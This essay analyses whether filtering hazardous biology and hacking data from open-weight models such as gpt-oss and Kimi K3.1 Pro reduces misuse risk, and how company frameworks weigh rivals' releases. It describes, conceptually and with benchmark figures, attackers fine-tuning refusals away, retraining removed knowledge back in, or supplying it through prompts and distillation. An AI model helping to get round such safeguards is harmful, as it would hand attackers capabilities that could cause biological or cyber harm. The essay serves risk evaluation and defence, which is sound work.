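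The advantage also disappears once one capable person adds the knowledge back and shares the result. METR (2025), a non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's safety testing of gpt-oss, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights. The start-up might mean no harm, but a novice could then download its model without paying for any training. OpenAI treated this case as outside the scope of its tests.

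These points suggest that filtering one model makes some difference, but mainly to attackers with little skill, money or patience. It changes almost nothing for a well-organised group that can rent hardware and judge the model's answers. Such a group probably has a better chance than the others of carrying out a biological attack, so the number of people a filter stops may be a poor guide to how much risk it removes.

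### The case of gpt-oss

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are a useful test case because the company filtered them and then compared the larger one with rival open-weight models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI, describe the comparison in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Their results contributed to the company's decision to release the models.

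OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects that it had built for GPT-4o. It also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The company did not disclose how many training documents the filters removed or what share of the hazardous material they caught. Neither document mentions removing text about hacking, so gpt-oss provides no evidence about filtering in that field.

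#### Estimating the worst case

Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, to learn what a determined attacker could turn it into after release. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it on biology with access to a web browser. They did something similar for hacking. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

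The biology tests compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, which were tested without extra training. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests on gpt-oss and R1-0528.

| Biology test | What it measures | gpt-oss after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 |
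| ProtocolQA | Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly ahead of R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions | Detailed answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Within the margin of error of all three rivals |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | Ahead by a statistically significant margin |
| SecureBio's four tests | Virology, molecular biology and work with pathogens | About 3–5 points ahead of R1-0528 |

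Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of models people could already download, but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI wrote in its model card that "no single open model consistently outperforms the others" in this area. The specially trained version of gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

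gpt-oss scored below o3 on every hacking test, and the extra training made little difference. Wallace and colleagues didn't compare it with other open-weight models on these tests, so the results don't show what gpt-oss added to the models already available for download.

In its biology tests, OpenAI first treated R1-0528 as the main rival to gpt-oss, and SecureBio found that the specially trained gpt-oss was generally ahead of it. While OpenAI was still testing, Moonshot and Alibaba released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which OpenAI judged competitive with gpt-oss. This resembles the third row of the invented example, except that the rivals arrived before the filtered model was public. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, DeepSeek and Alibaba released more models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable safety evaluations.

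#### What the close scores do and do not show

The benefit of filtering gpt-oss depends on how an unfiltered version would have scored, and OpenAI reported no results for one. If it would have scored ten points higher than Kimi K2, the filter kept the best available model about ten points weaker for a time. If it would have scored the same as the filtered version, the filter achieved nothing. The filtered model did about as well as its rivals, which is compatible with both possibilities, so this doesn't show that filtering failed.

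The nearest substitute for an unfiltered version was o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general ability. OpenAI had not filtered o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so Wallace and colleagues expected it to do better on biology tests. They gave it the same training to stop it refusing requests but found no such advantage, so in their view the filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

This is some evidence that halving the biology data had little effect, but it is weak evidence about removing hazardous knowledge altogether. A fact that appears in many documents will probably still appear in the half that remains. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, discarded every document it flagged. Wallace and colleagues also don't say whether o4-mini's training data had gone through the GPT-4o filters. If it had, the comparison tested only the effect of halving the biology data.

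The tests may also have missed an effect of filtering. Many of them measure the ability to find mistakes in ordinary laboratory work, which a model can learn from harmless biology. The specially trained gpt-oss could also search the web for information that the filters had removed, but web access can't be the whole explanation. When the released gpt-oss was tested without browsing, at least one rival scored at or near its level on most tests, and gpt-oss still led on TroubleshootingBench.

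OpenAI's worst-case estimate has gaps that bias it in opposite directions. OpenAI gave rival models no extra training, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them, which makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. It also did not train gpt-oss on the documents it had filtered out, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this might have made the model more capable than their own training did. They suggest, from the o4-mini comparison, that attackers may not gain much quickly by adding biology data back. But if halving the biology data had no measurable effect, restoring that half would achieve little, and the comparison doesn't show what training on the documents caught by the hazardous-knowledge filters would do.

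## Does filtering protect against the next rise in capability?

OpenAI's gpt-oss ended up about level with its rivals, but the argument for filtering is clearest when a new model would otherwise be much better at a harmful task than anything people can already download. Older unfiltered models would remain available, but they don't improve, so if the new model lacks the hazardous knowledge, an attacker who picks the best model gets the same help after the release as before it.

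The benefit grows if developers keep filtering. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 70 on the invented scale used earlier, and the next three record-breaking models would score 80, 88 and 95 without filtering. If filtering keeps all three below 70, the best model attackers can download still scores 70 after the third release, which is 25 points lower than it would be without filtering. But releasing a single unfiltered model that scores 95 would eliminate that benefit.

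This reasoning assumes that a filter keeps the new model below the old maximum, that attackers use one model at a time, and that nobody puts the missing knowledge back. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on 24 October 2026, gives some evidence on the first assumption.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning environments while keeping general coding skills, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. An environment is a set of these tasks and the software that scores them. Removing hacking environments takes away a model's practice at hacking, in addition to the facts and examples it would have learned from the text.

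Moonshot apparently did not set out to teach the model to hack. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company found security content and vulnerability-research tasks already mixed into its environments and its mid-training text, the smaller, more carefully chosen collection used in a later stage of training.

These stages come late in training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a large amount of further reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, keeping the same 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. K3 could already attack small, weakly defended networks. Moonshot therefore seems to have limited what the model learned on top of K3 but left K3's existing knowledge in place. This is not pretraining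 data filtering in the strict sense. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the removed documents, so their resistance to fine-tuning may not carry over to K3.1 Pro.

#### The effect on hacking ability

Moonshot measured the effect with an internal benchmark called xdev-bench-hard, in which a model must find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the risk-reduction measures scored 90.5%. Moonshot acknowledged that the filtered model was still better at these tasks than its predecessor.

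Filtering lowered the score by 9.5 points, which doubled the share of problems the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. If the problems that only the unfiltered model solved were the hardest ones, the loss could matter more than it appears to from the percentages. It could also matter less, because an attacker can try again after a failure.

Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the comparison. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that the announcement is a launch post, not a technical report, though he finds its account of the reduced hacking ability unusually frank. He also noted in October that Moonshot had not yet released the weights, only promised them by 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they appeared on Hugging Face that Wednesday, meeting the deadline.

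Outsiders can now test the filtered model themselves, but they would need the unfiltered version to measure the effect of filtering. It is also unclear whether the "measures" consisted only of removing data. If Moonshot also trained the model to refuse hacking tasks, the model would regain some of the 9.5 points once somebody removed the refusals.

Moonshot's filtered model, K3.1 Pro, still seems to be a capable general model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents working through a computer's command line, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. An outside ranking, Agent Arena, which compares how models perform in users' real tasks, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. These results don't show how much capability the model lost to filtering, since Moonshot has published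 no coding scores for the unfiltered version. But a model this capable is a fairer test of filtering than the small models in the 2025 experiments.

### Two maximums

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The absolute frontier includes closed models, so a company can meet this standard and still give attackers a much better model than any they could previously download.

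Moonshot's own benchmark results suggest that this is what happened:

| Test | K3.1 Pro | K3.1 Pro without the measures | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xdev-bench-hard (internal) | 81.0% | 90.5% | 57.1% | 85.7% | Not reported |
| ExploitBench | 74.7% | Not reported | 54.4% | Not reported | 100% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ExploitGym | 20.7% | Not reported | 15.0% | Not reported | 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra) |

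K3.1 Pro scored below the closed models on both tests where Moonshot listed their scores, but this is only weak evidence that filtering was necessary to meet the company's aim. GPT-6 Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench, so no new model, filtered or not, could have raised the maximum there. On the internal test, where Moonshot did compare the filtered and unfiltered versions, it gave no scores for closed models.

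The picture is different for downloadable models. GLM-5.3 was the strongest of them for hacking in early October, and K3.1 Pro beat it on all three tests. If GLM-5.3 was still the best available model, the formula from the previous section gives:

benefit = max(57.1, 90.5) − max(57.1, 81.0) = 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5

The best score available to attackers rose by 23.9 points with filtering and would have risen by 33.4 without it. Filtering therefore prevented a little over a quarter of the increase.

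The benefit of filtering would be smaller if people can download that version of the DeepSeek model. In that case, the best available score was already 85.7, and the filtered K3.1 Pro did not raise it on this test. The unfiltered version would have raised it to 90.5, so filtering would have prevented an increase of 4.8 points. Filtering would still have done what its supporters hope for by preventing a new maximum.

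An attacker usually cares more about the most capable open-weight model than about the most capable model overall. GPT-6 Astra may be much better at writing exploits than K3.1 Pro, but its public version refuses advanced exploit requests.

The absolute frontier still matters because, if closed models reached a given level of hacking ability some months ago, software companies have had a chance to use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable open-weight model. Moonshot's standard therefore makes most sense as a promise that open-weight models won't overtake the tools available to defenders. How reassuring that is depends on how much time defenders get. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, close to the 76% that leading American models averaged when UK AISI and CAISI tested them in July. K3 scored 32% at that time. Moonshot may have run the test differently, so the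 figures may not be comparable. If they are, a downloadable model took about three months to nearly match that average, even after its developer had tried to limit its hacking ability.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, uses a stricter comparison. The company mainly considered whether publishing its Inkling models would add substantial risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. By this standard, K3.1 Pro's large lead over GLM-5.3 would count against releasing K3.1 Pro, however far it trailed GPT-6 Astra. Thinking Machines also argues that a release isn't justified just because the model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities.

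All of this concerns hacking, the only subject that Moonshot is reported to have filtered. A model filtered for one kind of harm can still be the most capable open-weight model for another. K3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark that does not test weapons knowledge, compared with 79.6% for GLM-5.3 and 81.9% for Claude Opus 5.5.

### What a delay is worth

If a rival will eventually release an equally capable unfiltered model, filtering can only postpone the harm. The delay can still be valuable because fewer attacks happen in the meantime, and defenders can use the time to make changes that keep helping afterward.

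Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unfiltered model would lead to 20 more serious break-ins a month. Delaying it by three months prevents 60. If companies use those months to fix half of the flaws that attackers would have exploited, the model leads to only 10 more break-ins a month once it arrives, so the delay keeps preventing 10 a month. If companies do nothing, the benefit stops at 60.

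#### How long the delay lasts

UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, which gives a rough idea of how quickly they catch up. How long a filter's benefit lasts depends on when an unfiltered open-weight rival catches up with the filtered model, and some rivals are already close, so the estimate doesn't measure that duration directly.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives an example of how quickly a lead can disappear. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, the company's set of long hacking problems. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had too by the summer. The best closed models had improved since then, and Irregular still found them clearly stronger on the hardest tasks.

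Open-weight developers also overtake each other quickly. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's about ten weeks later. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scores 20 points higher on ExploitBench. On Moonshot's internal test, the DeepSeek model scores only 4.8 points below the unfiltered K3.1 Pro. The last few points on a test are often the hardest, but closing that gap seems more likely to take a few months at most than a year.

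A rival's release could end the delay, but so could someone retraining K3.1 Pro and publishing the result. Moonshot's licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, subject to some conditions for large businesses. A security company could therefore retrain it for a legitimate purpose and publish it, like the biology start-up in METR's example.

#### What defenders could do with the time

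A delay of a few months can be useful in computer security. A software company can use a stronger closed model to search its code, repair the flaws it finds and send customers an update. Each repair protects against anyone who would have used a later model to exploit the same flaw. But old equipment and abandoned software would remain nearly as vulnerable as before, because nobody is looking for the flaws or nobody installs the repairs.

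Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help defenders by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that receive little attention. Filtering out too much could weaken this benefit, because a model trained without vulnerability research may be bad at finding flaws. Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws, but an attacker also needs a working exploit, while a defender can often repair suspicious code without proving that anyone could exploit it. A filter that removes material on building exploits could therefore hinder attackers more than defenders. Moonshot hasn't reported results that measure finding flaws and building exploits separately.

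Biological defences take longer to build. Companies that make DNA to order can improve their checks on customers and orders, but new laws, vaccine research and stocks of protective equipment often take years. A three-month delay would add little if these projects had not already begun. But a single biological attack could do far more damage than most computer attacks, so removing even a small chance of one for three months may be worth a great deal.

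Delay also lets a developer decide later whether to release the hazardous knowledge. Thinking Machines argues for releasing models in stages, each giving more people access, and points out that a model it holds back today may become less risky as conditions change. A developer could likewise publish a filtered model first and add security knowledge later if defences improve. It can't publish an unfiltered model first and remove the knowledge later, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. Thinking Machines adds that the stages have to move quickly enough for what defenders learn to remain relevant.

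### Working out what the developer removed

A capable model may be able to reconstruct facts missing from its training data by reasoning from general principles, proposing an answer and checking it. If so, filtering would become less effective as models improved. Developers could respond by removing more of the neighbouring science, but at some point this would remove the knowledge and reasoning ability that make the model useful.

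This worry seems more serious for hacking than for biology. Writing an exploit takes the same understanding of programs as writing and debugging ordinary code, and a model with access to a computer can test its guesses within seconds. Much of the hazardous knowledge in biology consists of experimental results. A model might predict some of them, but plausible predictions are often wrong, and confirming them requires laboratory work.

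K3.1 Pro's results are consistent with this worry, since it became better at hacking than K3 even though Moonshot had removed hacking tasks from its further training. General practice at coding and at long tasks probably helped. But this is poor evidence that a model can rediscover knowledge it never had, because K3 already had some hacking knowledge, and K3.1 Pro may just have become better at using it. Moonshot may also have missed some of the relevant data. Separating these explanations would require filtering the training data of a model this size from the start of pretraining, and no developer appears to have published such an experiment.

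### Looking it up instead

An attacker can give a filtered model the information it lacks, using a search engine or an older unfiltered model, without waiting for it to work that information out. An older model that has the right facts and a newer one that reasons well may be more useful to the attacker together than either is alone, so older models may become more dangerous as newer ones improve.

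The formula used so far assumes that attackers choose one model, so it leaves out what they could do with several together. Suppose an old unfiltered model scores 70, and the new model scores 80 unfiltered and 40 filtered. If attackers use only one model, filtering keeps them at 70 instead of 80, a benefit of 10 points. If they could score 76 by using the old model and the filtered one together, the benefit falls to 4 points. Even a filtered model that scores very low on its own can raise the maximum score attackers can reach.

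*Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence that a model can make up for filtered knowledge by using information in its prompt. Its filtered models nearly matched the unfiltered one when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This test was easier than a real attack because the researchers had already chosen the right document for each question. A real attacker would have to know what was missing and judge whether the answer was reliable. A stronger model might help with this too, by comparing sources and finding contradictions.

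O'Brien used to believe that a model would add little for someone who could already find the relevant document. In autumn 2026 he wrote that he had changed his mind, because he had been thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025, which mostly answered questions. By late 2026, models were doing large parts of the work themselves. O'Brien already knew how to program, but he said that a group of Claude models helped him enormously by running his experiments day and night. Similarly, an attacker who has all the necessary documents may lack the time or skill to use them, and a filtered model could supply both.

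O'Brien still thinks filtering prevents a model from learning the removed material, and he didn't retract the paper's experimental results. But he now thinks the paper was too optimistic about what this achieves for open-weight models. An attacker can train the knowledge back in or put it in the prompt, and he thinks the paper should have concentrated on those weaknesses. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to stop working as models become more capable. He thinks a robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the hazardous material later and from reasoning about it when a user supplies it. Nobody knows how to do that yet, and he urges open-weight developers to invest in the research immediately.

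He also worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution, though it isn't clear how many do. Moonshot has claimed only that its measures reduced hacking performance, and by its own figures, much of the ability remained.

O'Brien's criticism is convincing for hacking, where a model can do most of the work once it has the information. It is somewhat less convincing for biology, because a model can't handle cells or notice that a sample looks wrong. The model could still plan experiments and interpret their results, and a person with laboratory training might benefit from that more than from any single fact.

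### Distillation from an unfiltered model

Hazardous knowledge can also return before a model's release, through distillation. If an older model generates training text that contains this knowledge, the new model can learn it even if the developer has removed every dangerous human-written document.

This gives developers who filter their data a reason to care how other models were trained. A company could filter its web data thoroughly and then ask an unfiltered open-weight model to write millions of coding exercises. Some of the exercises would probably contain security material, much as hacking tasks turned up in Moonshot's environments. The company could run the same filter on them, but a filter designed for web pages may miss explanations written in a different style. Chen and colleagues suspected the reverse mismatch in their experiment.

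How much hazardous knowledge leaks depends on what the older model will write. If The Decoder's explanation of K3's weak exploit scores is right, copying a closed model that blocks hacking requests passes on little hacking knowledge. Copying an unfiltered open-weight model could pass on much more, because users can remove its refusals.

Nobody appears to have measured a case in which distillation undid a filter, so the size of this problem is uncertain.

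### Training the knowledge back in

Fine-tuning is the most direct way to restore what a developer removed. Wei and colleagues found in 2025 that filtered knowledge returned quickly in some biological models, though the result may not apply to language models.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi offered a partial answer with DETER, a method that adds a second safeguard to filtering. They kept the most strongly medical part of the text they had filtered out. Throughout pretraining, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on this text, changing the model's weights to make it worse at predicting medical writing.

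The table gives the amount of medical text that each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering with DETER | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

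The trend is encouraging for DETER, which became much harder to undo as the models grew, while filtering alone became no harder. This happened even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker DETER setting for the largest model to protect its general performance. At that size, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents only doubled the amount of text needed to restore the knowledge, and a standard unlearning method increased it by about half.

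DETER had little effect on general ability but did more damage to biology, the subject closest to medicine. In biology, the largest model's error rose about a third more than it did with filtering alone. A developer trying to remove weapons knowledge while preserving useful biology would face the same difficulty.

The twentyfold increase is less impressive in absolute terms because filtering alone provided so little resistance in this experiment. Two million tokens is about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model. When fine-tuning continued beyond that point, the DETER models still did worse on medical questions than models protected by filtering alone, but lost their advantage over the models with token-level filtering.

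K3.1 Pro is also more than 2,000 times larger than the largest DETER model. If the trend continued at that scale, restoring the knowledge could become very expensive, but results from four small models are not enough to predict that. K3.1 Pro's size already provides some protection against retraining, since its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes in a standard format and retraining a model needs considerably more memory than running it.

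Moonshot could not simply have added DETER to K3.1 Pro, because the method works during pretraining and K3 had finished pretraining before Moonshot began building the new version. A developer in that position would have to train a new base model or accept that the existing one contains some of the hazardous knowledge.

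## May a developer cite rivals' models as a reason not to filter?

Filtering takes work and removes some useful knowledge along with the hazardous kind. A developer whose model trails its rivals might reasonably ask why it should filter, since an attacker who picks the best available model gets the same help whether or not it does. Whether that justifies not filtering depends partly on how governments and companies should measure risk, and on whether a developer is responsible for harm that would have happened anyway.

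### The case for judging releases by what they add

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already pose. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known case for this standard in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that evidence of a model giving dangerous instructions means little unless we also know what people could already find with a search engine. They said assessors should identify a specific threat, work out how serious it is without open-weight models, and consider existing defences before measuring what the model adds. Assessors should also consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. They found that research at the time was too incomplete to establish marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

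The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, reasoned similarly in a 2024 report on open-weight models. It wanted to avoid restricting these models more tightly than other technologies with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It recommended that the government monitor the risks instead of restricting the weights. By January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a high-level consensus had emerged that openness should be judged by marginal risk.

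An invented example, on the same 0-to-100 scale as before, shows the appeal of citing rivals' models. Suppose a government requires filtering for any open-weight model that would score above 60, but a foreign company has already published one that scores 80. A domestic developer whose model would score 70 must filter it. Vaccine researchers lose some useful biology knowledge, and the rule prevents no harm because attackers download the foreign model instead.

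Added risk is hard to measure. Casper and colleagues still list the added risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as an open uncertainty. When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its rivals, several results were within the margin of error, which is consistent with either no added risk or a small one. A developer that wants to release its model has an obvious interest in treating a small added risk as none.

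Much therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. If critics must show that a release adds risk, weak tests favour release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put the burden on developers, arguing that companies should publish weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. They reject precedent as a justification, pointing out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. If every such release counts as a precedent, the least careful company sets the standard for the others.

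Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe is easier to justify for severe and irreversible harms than for minor ones. But a developer could spend months trying to prove this for a model that adds no risk beyond that of the open-weight models already available.

### Company rules that depend on other companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release, has an explicit rule about rivals. The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability in biology or hacking needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

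If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

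Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The clause is stricter than a right to copy a careless rival, and OpenAI must confirm the release rather than guess what others will do. But OpenAI doesn't specify how much more protective its safeguards must be. Suppose a rival provides protection of 20, on the scale used earlier for weakest-link goods, while OpenAI provides 60. OpenAI could drop to 21 and still be more protective. If several companies adopted the same clause, all of them could end up only slightly more protective than the worst one.

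The condition about overall risk protects better against this, but it depends on OpenAI's own assessment. If that assessment turned out to be wrong for an open-weight model, OpenAI couldn't add a filter to copies people had already downloaded.

OpenAI also takes rivals into account without invoking this clause. Its internal safety group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not need an exception to release gpt-oss, because it judged the model to be below the High threshold, but the comparison with rival models still contributed to the decision.

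These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI also does not always wait for others to act. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, chief executive Sam Altman said after the company paused some training in August that the whole field needed shared standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

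#### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies have written similar provisions. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Both companies have since revised these documents.

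Meta's 2025 framework reserved the highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a natural reading, a model that only matched a model that a rival had already published would not reach that level, however dangerous both were.

OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", which OpenAI judges against what people could do with existing tools and no frontier AI, giving the tools of 2021 as an example. A rival's model therefore doesn't stop a harm from counting as net new under OpenAI's criterion, but it could under Meta's.

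#### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, also lets developers compare models, allowing a lighter assessment if a developer's model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. However, the reference model's own risks must be acceptable, and the developer must know enough about it to make the comparison. A dangerous rival model would not qualify merely because anyone can download it. This avoids the main weakness of the marginal standard, which is that one company can use another's carelessness as an excuse.

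#### Z.ai's framework

Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, has also endorsed comparisons with existing models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), its joint document with the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, considers the added risk minimal if a model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, standardised testing for models that match them, and lighter measures for models well below them.

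Because the comparison is with closed models, someone could judge GLM-5.3 "well below" them at hacking, where it lagged by six to seven months. That could justify light testing, even though the model gave attackers more help than anything else they could download.

Besides the comparison with closed models, Tse and colleagues propose "red lines", outcomes they consider unacceptable. A developer should suspend the release of any model that crosses one. They argue that open-weight models need lower danger thresholds than hosted ones, because anyone can modify them and they can't be withdrawn. They also describe filtering as one of the most durable defences available. So a developer following this framework could cite a rival's model to justify less testing, but not crossing a red line.

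### Small increases that add up

Each release in a series can pass a marginal-risk test even if the releases together make attackers much more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this problem and describes marginal risk more cautiously than the previous edition did, calling it "one approach" that is complex in practice.

Suppose the best available model scores 60, and a rule lets developers skip filtering if their new model is no more than 3 points better than the best model already available. Ten unfiltered models then appear, each 2 points better than the last.

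| Release | Score | Increase over previous best | Increase over the original 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 62 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 64 | 2 | 4 |
| 5th | 70 | 2 | 10 |
| 10th | 80 | 2 | 20 |

Every release passes, and together they add 20 points. A single model that jumped from 60 to 80 would have failed. If strong open-weight models keep arriving every month or two, as they did in the summer of 2026, ten releases would take less than two years.

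Barring developers from counting their own earlier models wouldn't solve this. Two companies could take turns, each releasing a model 2 points better than the other's last one, and each could truthfully say its model barely improved on its rival's. They wouldn't need to plan this, because ordinary competition produces the same pattern.

The increases may also be too small to detect. If a test has a margin of error of 3 points, none of the ten releases would show a clear increase on its own. And harm may not rise in proportion to the score. An exploit could start working reliably with one of the releases, even if that release raises the score no more than the others.

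Whether a developer must filter also depends on the size of the permitted increase. On Moonshot's internal hacking test, the unfiltered Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 4.8 points higher than the DeepSeek model. If people could already download that DeepSeek model, a 3-point limit would have required Moonshot to filter, but a 5-point limit would not have. No published research establishes which limit a regulator should choose.

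#### A fixed baseline

The obvious remedy is to compare every new model with the original baseline. With the baseline fixed at 60 and the same 3-point allowance, the first release passes at 62 and the second fails at 64.

OpenAI sets its High threshold in biology against a fixed baseline, comparing the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, uses the same year. Because the baseline is fixed, ten small improvements since 2021 would count together. OpenAI also uses a moving comparison for safeguards, so a rival's release can affect the safeguards a model requires but can't lower its High classification.

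A fixed baseline has the opposite weakness because it can forbid a release that gives attackers nothing new, as in the example of the domestic developer. The more often foreign developers ignore the rule, the more of these harmless releases it forbids.

Tse and colleagues suggest instead that the limit on acceptable capability should depend partly on how well society can withstand misuse, for example through better computer security or checks on DNA orders. A model that is too dangerous to publish today could become acceptable after defences improve. A rival's reckless release wouldn't raise the limit, because it does nothing to improve defences. Better defences seem a stronger reason to relax a limit than the existence of another dangerous model. However, this rule would still forbid some releases that make no difference because similar models are already available, and a society's defences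 are probably harder to measure than a model's capabilities.

A moving baseline estimates what one more release would change, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether a filter is worthwhile. A fixed baseline tracks how dangerous the available models have become overall. A government that used only a moving baseline could approve every release and never notice that it needs stronger defences. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

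### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer could accept all of this and still argue that publishing an unfiltered model is not wrong if doing so makes no difference. Philosophers have discussed this defence for decades, often using weapons work as the example.

Jonathan Glover's paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) distinguished two versions of the argument in its title. In one, a person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each plainly harms somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone.

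Glover thought it absurd that this should excuse the bandits. He proposed that when a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each act counts as a hundredth of that harm. The ten releases in the table resemble the second raid. Each developer added 2 points, which still count as its share of the harm even though nobody could detect them.

In the other version, the contribution makes no difference because somebody else would have done the same thing. Glover's arithmetic doesn't help here, because the effect of refusing is zero, not small. He allowed that this excuse could sometimes succeed, but thought people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as the influence of their behaviour on others. He also discussed a stricter view, named after the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to be the one who brings an evil into the world, even if someone else will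 do so anyway. That would require a developer to filter regardless of what its rivals do. But a person following this view could avoid taking part in an evil while leaving other people considerably worse off and protecting nobody.

#### When each developer can point to the other

Derek Parfit examined a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway. If that were a sufficient excuse, neither would have done anything wrong, which is hard to believe.

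Suppose the best available model scores 60, and AI developers A and B are each about to publish a model that would score 80 without filtering and 40 with it.

| Developer A | Developer B | Best available model |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't filter | Doesn't filter | 80 |
| Filters | Doesn't filter | 80 |
| Doesn't filter | Filters | 80 |
| Filters | Filters | 60 |

If neither A nor B filters, each can correctly claim that its filter alone would have changed nothing, but together they have given attackers 20 more points of help. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

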